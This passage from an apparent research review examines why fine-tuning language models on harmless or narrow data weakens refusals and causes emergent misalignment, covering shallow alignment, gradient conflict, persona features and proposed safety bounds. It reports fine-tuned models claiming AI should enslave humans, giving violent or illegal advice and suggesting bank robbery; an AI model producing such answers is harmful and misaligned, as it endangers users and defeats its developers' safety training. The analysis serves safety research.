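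The weight decay that worked best for fine-tuning was sometimes worse for pre-training. When the model was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower pre-training loss than 0.3, but the model trained with 0.1 learned new tasks less well. A developer who chooses a starting model by its pre-training loss could therefore end up with one that is harder to specialise. Han and colleagues measured only how well the models learned new tasks, so it remains unclear whether higher weight decay also reduces forgetting.

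## Why can harmless domain data weaken safety?

Harmless public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over the data, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second dataset, Dolly, did slightly less damage.

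Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data might weaken safety because models forget their safety training, or because data that rewards helpfulness works against harmlessness. They didn't test either explanation, and the Alpaca and Dolly datasets they used contain general instructions rather than domain data.

### Which data weakens refusals?

Newer models have the same weakness, but it depends heavily on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

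| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

The MedQA result is encouraging for a hospital, but the runs were short and trained only the attention layers. Cao and colleagues also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, and those models then complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. They didn't fully fine-tune any model on medical data. Runs that differed only in their random seed also had results up to 26 points apart.

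### The opening words of an answer

Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A pre-trained model has been trained on enough refusals to complete one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the opening words likely.

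The researchers then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pre-trained models at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Ordinary safety training does little to change the model's predictions for later tokens because people don't write example refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that always refuses at once never produces the later text, so it is never penalised for it.

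The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening times the probability of the harmful remainder given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 50% to 0.1% but doesn't change the probability of the remainder. Harmful answers then become 500 times rarer. If later training on helpful answers makes compliant openings common again, harmful answers also become common again, because safety training didn't make the model less likely to continue harmfully after a compliant opening.

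To test this, the 2024 study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless tasks with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak penalty on changes to later ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful answers, with the score on the new task after the slash.

| Training data | Before | Ordinary SFT | Opening tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 / 25.5 | 23.4 / 51.7 | 3.2 / 50.1 |
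| Database queries | 1.5 / 14.9 | 15.4 / 99.1 | 3.2 / 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 / 25.5 | 3.3 / 41.7 | 2.0 / 37.4 |

Protecting the opening of responses prevented most of the safety loss, and only mathematics performance dropped noticeably. But although Google's Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% of its refusals with the same three words, ordinary SFT on the same data raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Shallow safety training therefore makes a safety loss possible, but something else must determine whether it happens.

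Recent work, including *ShallowDefend* (2026), still describes current models as shallow in this sense. The description fits what models write better than what they represent internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly indicated that the text was harmful, and this signal was stronger when more of the answer had been written.

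### Do some harmless examples conflict with safety?

Another explanation blames particular training examples. A small step of size η on one example changes the loss on safety data by about

−η × (gradient of the safety loss · gradient of the example's loss)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the safety loss rises. An example can conflict with safety in this way without mentioning anything dangerous. Cao and colleagues list several earlier versions of this idea, which attribute the decline in safety to examples that resemble harmful ones, outliers in the dataset, or similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data.

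In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether avoiding conflict prevents the loss of safety. They used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by conflict. They then trained Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, and two versions of it with extra safety training, on the 100 least conflicting examples from each ranking, and compared this with training on 100 random examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

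| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons but never came close to preventing it. However, Guo and colleagues trained aggressively, using full fine-tuning for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw large losses in general capability. In the main experiment, 100 Alpaca examples also lowered the released model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. Almost any data may do harm at such a high learning rate, and conflict could matter more in gentler training. With LoRA, the same number of examples didn't weaken the released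 model's refusals.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ranking methods based on raw gradients favour examples with short answers, which don't always do more harm. The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the three mathematics runs that weakened refusal all used OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The other six models barely changed.

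### A pull back towards pre-training

Safety training uses far less data than pre-training, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes it easier to undo. They call this elasticity. Like Lin and colleagues, they treat a language model as a compressor. Their theorem considers one model that compresses a large dataset, a small one and a little new data. As the amount of new data grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, and its compression of the small one worsens faster, in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, performance on the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as performance on the pre-training data.

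The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning, the model trains on the new data last, without the other two datasets, so the theorem doesn't describe how gradient descent causes forgetting. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments do train in sequence. In one, they trained models to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on negative reviews. Models trained on more positive examples started out more positive but lost this faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pre-trained behaviour. Safety data gave the same pattern, which was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. But the second stage always taught the opposite of the first, which medical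 or legal data doesn't do.

The results on harmless data are also hard to explain by elasticity. In the theorem, the loss depends on the amount of new data, yet equal numbers of Alpaca and MedQA examples had very different effects. Larger models also did not consistently become less safe in the runs by Cao and colleagues. The highest compliance after LoRA training was 33.7% for Qwen3 8B, 35.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 21.9% for the 32-billion one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that examples differ in their effects because those with large gradients pull the model most strongly towards its pre-trained state. This proposal makes elasticity much harder to distinguish from the conflict explanation.

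### Why a random update should miss

None of these explanations predicts how quickly safety is lost during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a rate from the shape of the loss. This is a different group from the Springer and colleagues who studied overtraining. The derivation starts from the quadratic rule based on the Fisher information matrix F, here calculated on safety prompts, and assumes that only a few directions in parameter space matter much for safety.

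A random update would almost entirely miss those directions. If a model has n parameters and d sensitive directions, an average share of d/n of the update's squared length falls in them. For a random update of length η, the expected safety loss is about

η² / (2n) × (sum of the eigenvalues of F)

A model might have a billion parameters and 100 sensitive directions, each with an eigenvalue of 100, and no sensitivity elsewhere. An update of length 0.1 in a random direction would then raise the loss by 0.00000005 nats on average. An update of the same length entirely within the sensitive directions would raise it by 0.5 nats, ten million times as much.

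Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety because the domain loss determines the direction of each update, and that direction changes during training.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues describe a case in which training looks safe at first and then turns towards the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of F's curvature lies in d directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
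- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the parameters, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The strength of this effect, γ, is the minimum length of F^½PHg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and P keeps only the sensitive part of a vector.

In gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters move with velocity −g. As they move, g itself changes, which gives them an acceleration of Hg. After time t, the total movement is approximately

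−t g + ½ t² H g

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions because of the second part of the condition. The second term does contribute, so the drift into those directions grows as t². The safety loss is proportional to the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴. The leading term of the bound is γ²t⁴/8.

An example with two parameters makes this easier to follow. Let a be a parameter that helps with the domain and s one to which safety is sensitive, both starting at zero, with

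domain loss = −a − 0.2 × a × s
safety loss = 50 × s²

At the start, changing s has no effect on the domain loss, because s is multiplied by a and a is zero. Training therefore changes only a. Once a has grown, raising s also lowers the domain loss, so training starts to increase s. Approximately, a = t and s = 0.1t².

| Time t | Drift in s | Safety loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
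| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the safety loss by 16. A developer who checked safety a quarter of the way through would find almost no change. Springer and colleagues suggest that the safety failures that seem sudden in practice are this smooth but steep growth.

### Does the fourth-power law follow?

The proof assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning that its probabilities on safety prompts exactly match the ideal ones. An appendix weakens this assumption but still requires that no small update could make the model appreciably safer. Real starting models may not meet this requirement. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, training on harmless science data slightly reduced one Llama model's harmful responses.

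The law also applies only to an early period of unspecified length. If the first gradient has even a small component in the sensitive directions, the loss initially grows as t². The fourth-power phase can begin only when the turning gradient causes more drift than this initial component, and it ends when the local approximation fails. Su and Zhang found that ordinary fine-tuning moved well outside the range where they had checked such approximations.

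The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from the t⁴ term, but t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small (ten times as large at t = 0.1). The lower bound can therefore be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

The two-parameter example shows why this matters. Replacing the safety loss with 50 × (s − 0.1a²)² leaves its curvature at the start unchanged, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But training follows the curve s = 0.1a² almost exactly, and the new safety loss is zero on that curve. The model drifts in s without becoming noticeably less safe, because the safety-sensitive direction turns as the parameters move. An appendix to the paper accounts for this turning by requiring the coupling to outweigh it, which excludes this example. The main result doesn't include that requirement, and the appendix keeps the t³ error. The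 condition therefore describes a plausible way for training to make a model less safe, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that this is "structurally inevitable".

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check whether safety depends on few directions, they calculated F from the gradients of 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration was guaranteed.

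They then fine-tuned the models on several datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, where Δw is the compressed change in the weights. With full fine-tuning, harmless datasets mostly had lower scores than datasets containing bad advice or harmful answers. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship to harm. A developer can use the score before safety testing but not before training, because calculating it requires the finished weights. The score also rises with the size of the update, so a high score doesn't prove that the update points in an especially dangerous direction.

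The harm done by the harmless datasets varied widely. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

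Mathematics was the domain that weakened safety most in Qwen and least in Llama. This is consistent with a theory based on the interaction between task and model, but the researchers didn't measure the coupling γ that is supposed to explain the difference. They also didn't plot safety loss against training time, so their experiments don't test the exponent of 4.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about timing. They trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how its parameters moved towards those of a deliberately unsafe copy. The parameters moved quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. The late collapse in safety fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that the drift should speed up. The comparison is indirect, because the direction towards an unsafe copy need not be one of the sensitive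 directions in F.

In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusal, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. Growth proportional to t⁴ would have produced only 1/4,096 of the total rise by then. Compliance isn't the same as the loss in the theorem, but any phase of t⁴ growth in those runs was probably very short.

### Recognising harm without refusing

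A model could also stop refusing while still recognising that a request is harmful. According to Guo and colleagues, writing in September 2026, pre-training teaches a model what harmful content is, and safety training connects that knowledge to a refusal. They call this connection safety routing, and argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it but leaves the knowledge in place.

In one study, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one of the last layer's matrices, but made answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. Refusals were also easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to zero, and starting the answer with an apology reduced it from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model.

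The recovery results are limited evidence that anything from safety training survived fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that opening a response with an apology also leads a pre-trained model to refuse, even though it has had no safety training, so the same effect in a fine-tuned model doesn't prove that safety training survived. Ten refusal examples might simply teach a model to refuse more often, and Guo and colleagues don't report whether it began to refuse harmless requests.

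Copying the last layer's internal state from the starting model into the fine-tuned one, just before the answer began, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. But that state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the change had occurred.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea more directly. For each starting model, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal state to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied these probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned models, using the internal state at the end of the request and at the last token before the answer. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

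| Where the probe reads | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones the model went on to answer had moved furthest. Models whose compliance rose more lost more separation at that point, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

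This result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that recognition survives, but not with their view that only the last layers change. The models that lost refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The result also fits the idea that safety training is shallow, because the state just before the answer determines the answer's first token.

The result is limited because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Harmfulness is also detectable in models that have only been pre-trained, so the remaining separation may not come from safety training at all. And even if a probe detects this information, the model may not use it.

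### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, though they lead to different predictions. For example, safety might be lost in the opening words of a response because the gradient turned towards a few sensitive directions.

If shallow safety training is the main cause, deeper training should protect a model. Qi and colleagues found some support for this in 2024. After they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, it lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. To show that the depth of the training made the difference, rather than the amount, researchers would need to compare this model with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary refusals.

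The most useful test of the data explanation would train models on the same medical facts in two forms, exam questions and open-ended requests for help, with the same number of tokens and learning rate. If only the open-ended version weakened refusals, the cause would be the style of the answers, not the medical content. Measuring gradient conflict in both versions before training would show whether it predicts the difference.

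Elasticity and the finding that overtrained models are more fragile both predict that models with more pre-training will lose safety faster. Adding random noise to the weights could help distinguish the two explanations, because both noise and training should damage a fragile model. Elasticity predicts that harmless training specifically will bring the model's answers closer to those of its pre-trained version.

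To test the fourth-power law, researchers could train at a constant learning rate, save the model after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and measure KL(starting model‖tuned model) on safety prompts. If the law holds, the divergence should grow 16-fold each time the number of steps doubles, over some part of the run. Fourfold growth would instead suggest that the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start.

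The routing account needs a causal test. Researchers could take the starting model's internal state at a middle layer, just before it answers, and copy it into the same layer of the fine-tuned model. If refusals returned, the change would lie at or before that layer. If they returned only when researchers copied the state from a later layer, the damage would be nearer the output, as Guo and colleagues propose.

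## When does narrow training change behaviour outside the domain?

Some fine-tuned models suggest harmful actions to users who did not ask for anything harmful, on subjects that never came up in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It goes further than weakened refusals, which lead a model to help users who ask for something harmful. It also differs from forgetting, in which a model loses something it had, because the model generalises from narrow examples to a broad change in behaviour.

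### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers contained the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

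Three control models helped to identify the cause. One was trained on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. None showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differed from the main experiment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal, which looks malicious when the code secretly exposes a user to attack but not when the user wants it for a security lesson.

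The second control shows that this effect is different from weakened refusals. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, and the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests.

The rate of misaligned answers reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. It also rose when the models were asked to answer in a format similar to their training data, such as Python code.

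Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen programming model straight from pre-training, before it had any safety training. It gave misaligned answers far more often after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. This suggests that the erosion of safety training, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives as the explanation, doesn't fully explain the effect. However, the model answered everything in code, so they had to embed the questions in a programming task, which makes it harder to tell a malicious answer from merely insecure code.

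### Wrong advice on health, law and money

Flawed data from ordinary professional fields has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

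A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, which is further evidence against erosion as the main cause.

When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75% of the programming data. These were the lowest shares that showed an effect, but the experiments covered only a coarse set of mixtures, so smaller shares are not necessarily safe.

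Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any question from the training domain. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ after it, its score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate, 100%. The table gives the average score over all behaviours and datasets, and the change in a general capability score.

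| Model | Misalignment score | Change in capability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but good answers, and the controls scored close to zero for misalignment. Loss of capability can't explain the effect either, since several models became clearly misaligned while their capability scores stayed intact. But training did make answers less coherent, and the misalignment score covers only coherent answers. In Qwen3 8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points.

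Model size doesn't predict the score. Qwen3.8 may have scored near zero because of its unusual design, which meant that the LoRA adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

A short test can miss the problem. After training on insecure code, these eight models gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their average discrimination score still rose by 0.18.

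### Does the model take on a persona?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They added each feature's direction to the original model's internal state to test whether it made the model misaligned.

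The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also gave early warning of misalignment, rising when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still passed the misalignment test.

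One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. If the model is then fine-tuned on wrong medical answers, strengthening a malicious character makes those answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. The same character also lies and recommends crime, so those behaviours become more common too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

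Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it averages prompts in groups of up to 20 and uses the best layer of each model. But a developer can calculate the distances before training, which few other explanations of side effects allow.

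When Li and colleagues instead told the starting models to be evil, distance was not consistently related to malice. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. Their result is still consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training strengthens a malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

Their other results are evidence against a single misalignment direction. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Misalignment also depended on format, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved it on average even though the content stayed the same.

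### Why training finds the broad solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or to give bad advice more broadly. Both solutions can fit the training data equally well, because the data contains only medical questions. Which one the model learns depends on which one training reaches first, as in linear regression with more weights than the data can determine.

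A model with two parameters shows how this can favour the broad solution. Let u strengthen bad advice on every subject, and v strengthen it only on medical questions. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice is

medical questions: 3u + v
other questions: 3u

Here u has the larger multiplier because the model already has a well-developed "bad adviser" feature that a small change can strengthen. Both parameters start at zero, and fitting the training data requires a tendency of 3 on medical questions.

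| Solution | u | v | Distance moved | Tendency on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Broad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.7 |

All three solutions fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent takes the shortest route, so 90% of the bad tendency spreads to other subjects. Half would spread even if the multipliers were equal. A developer could force the narrow solution by penalising any change on non-medical questions, but training would then have to move the parameters more than three times as far.

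Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions in real language models in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters lowers the loss a lot, and stable if disturbing the parameters afterwards raises the loss only a little. The two-parameter model illustrates only efficiency, because the same disturbance would raise its squared error equally at any of the three solutions.

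In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but was less misaligned. They tried 29 schedules, and none gave a meaningful improvement. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach. However, a schedule changes only how training moves through the parameters and doesn't penalise the broad solution, so the result can't show that a narrow one is unavailable.

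A related experiment suggests that a narrower solution can exist. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies models that pick up unwanted traits when they train on another model's answers. Ordinary SFT gave 99.9% accuracy on the task and 29.6% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers fell to 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy, when training penalised movement along one internal direction linked to the trait. A strong KL penalty reduced them to 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 87.6%.

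### Sound data can have broad effects too

Emergent misalignment experiments mostly use faulty data, and their controls suggest that correct domain data doesn't make a model malicious. But another model usually wrote the control answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained on chemistry answers written by people, and even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than those with the most downvotes. Wang and colleagues similarly found that harmless human-written data made GPT-4o slightly misaligned after five to ten training steps, but its answers also became slightly incoherent, so general damage to the model may explain part of the effect.

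The reason for preferring a broad solution also applies to good data. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images after training on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. It suggests, as motivation rather than a proven result, that adding one constant shift to the internal state lowers the loss on every domain example at once, while learning to read each image better is harder. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average shift was about as strong with a blank image as with the right one.

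Biomedical training lowered this model's accuracy on a general image test from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting part of the shift raised it to 45.7%, so the shift caused much of the loss. Training on the other two domains did little damage, and the same correction barely helped a Llama model with a different design.

Fine-tuning on factually defensible answers can also change a model's opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of such answers that had passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then measured the model's political lean, on a scale from 0 to 1, on subjects outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment.

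| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice centred on structural causes | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

School mathematics scores stayed within one point of the starting model's, so an ordinary test of forgetting would not have detected the effect. The effect was smaller in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Graham and colleagues wrote the data with a deliberate slant, but a company's finance or personnel guidance could easily have a similar slant without anyone intending it.

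The tone of training data can by itself change a model's behaviour outside the domain. Training on accurate answers about food safety did not make the model more credulous, but training on the same content rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine made it more credulous about health and science, and less likely to push back against users' dangerous delusions. A dataset's subject therefore doesn't limit what a model learns from it, and checking every fact isn't enough to rule out side effects.

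Graham and colleagues suggest a preview that takes little compute: put five training examples in the starting model's prompt and ask it about unrelated subjects. This usually showed which way fine-tuning would shift the model's opinions, but underestimated the size of the shift. With the insecure-code data, however, the preview showed no broad misalignment, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

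## Can the safety cost of specialising be bounded in advance?

Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but a developer who knows this might still specialise the model if there were a guaranteed limit on how much safety it could lose. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared SFT with RL, make the most direct attempt to derive such a limit in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They study two ways of protecting safety during SFT: adding safety examples to the training loss, and keeping the parameters close to those of the starting model. For each, they prove an upper limit on lost safety and another on lost domain performance.

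### Measuring the losses

Chen and colleagues measure safety by the model's loss on ideal answers to safety prompts, minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on them. This safety gap is

G_s = average over safety prompts of KL(ideal answers‖model's answers)

The domain gap, G_f, is the same quantity for domain prompts and answers. Both are measured in nats per answer, and zero means a perfect match.

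By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability of refusing differs from the ideal by at most √(G_s/2), averaged over prompts, where G_s is the safety gap in nats. To guarantee an average difference of no more than 5 percentage points with this bound, a developer needs a gap of 0.005 nats or less. If the gap is 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 points and guarantees nothing.

### Adding safety data to the loss

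If the model's maker hasn't released its safety data, the developer needs a substitute. Training then minimises

domain loss + λ × loss on the substitute safety data

where λ sets how much safety counts. The theorem on safety gives the limit only up to constants, but the proof supplies them:

G_s ≤ 2C/λ + 2C × (M₁ + M₂) + average KL(original answers‖substitute answers)

M₁ is the summed difference in probability between the original and substitute prompts, and M₂ is the average of the same difference for answers. C is the model's largest possible loss on any answer. A heavier penalty and a closer substitute both lower the limit.

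The proof compares the tuned model with one that gives the substitute safety answers to every prompt. The tuned model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss can't be higher than the other model's. If it does worse on the safety data, it must do better on the domain data to compensate. Its advantage there is at most 2C, so its excess safety loss is at most 2C/λ. The other terms in the bound account for training the model on substitute safety data but evaluating it on the original data.

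For a language model, C is very large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 32,000⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, which makes C at least 1,037 nats. At λ = 0.5, the term 2C/λ is at least 4,149 nats. By comparison, a model that picked every token at random would have a safety gap of at most 1,037 nats.

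A simpler version of the argument does better by comparing the tuned model with the starting model. If training ends with a combined loss no higher than it began with, then

rise in loss on the safety data ≤ (fall in domain loss) / λ

The fall in domain loss can't exceed the starting model's domain loss, which a developer can measure before training. If that loss is 50 nats per answer and λ is 0.5, the safety loss can rise by at most 100 nats. That bound is 50 times too large to guarantee anything about refusals.

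The mismatch terms are also a problem because they count two prompts that differ only by a comma as completely different. If the original and substitute datasets share no prompts, M₁ takes its largest possible value, however similar the datasets look to a person.

### When safety and domain data share prompts

The theorem on domain performance depends on what Chen and colleagues call context overlap, meaning prompts that appear in both the safety data and the domain data:

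G_f ≤ λ × Σ (prompt's share of the safety data) × KL(safety answers‖domain answers)

The sum covers only the shared prompts. Domain performance can suffer more if the penalty is heavier, if shared prompts make up more of the safety data, or if the two datasets' answers to those prompts differ more.

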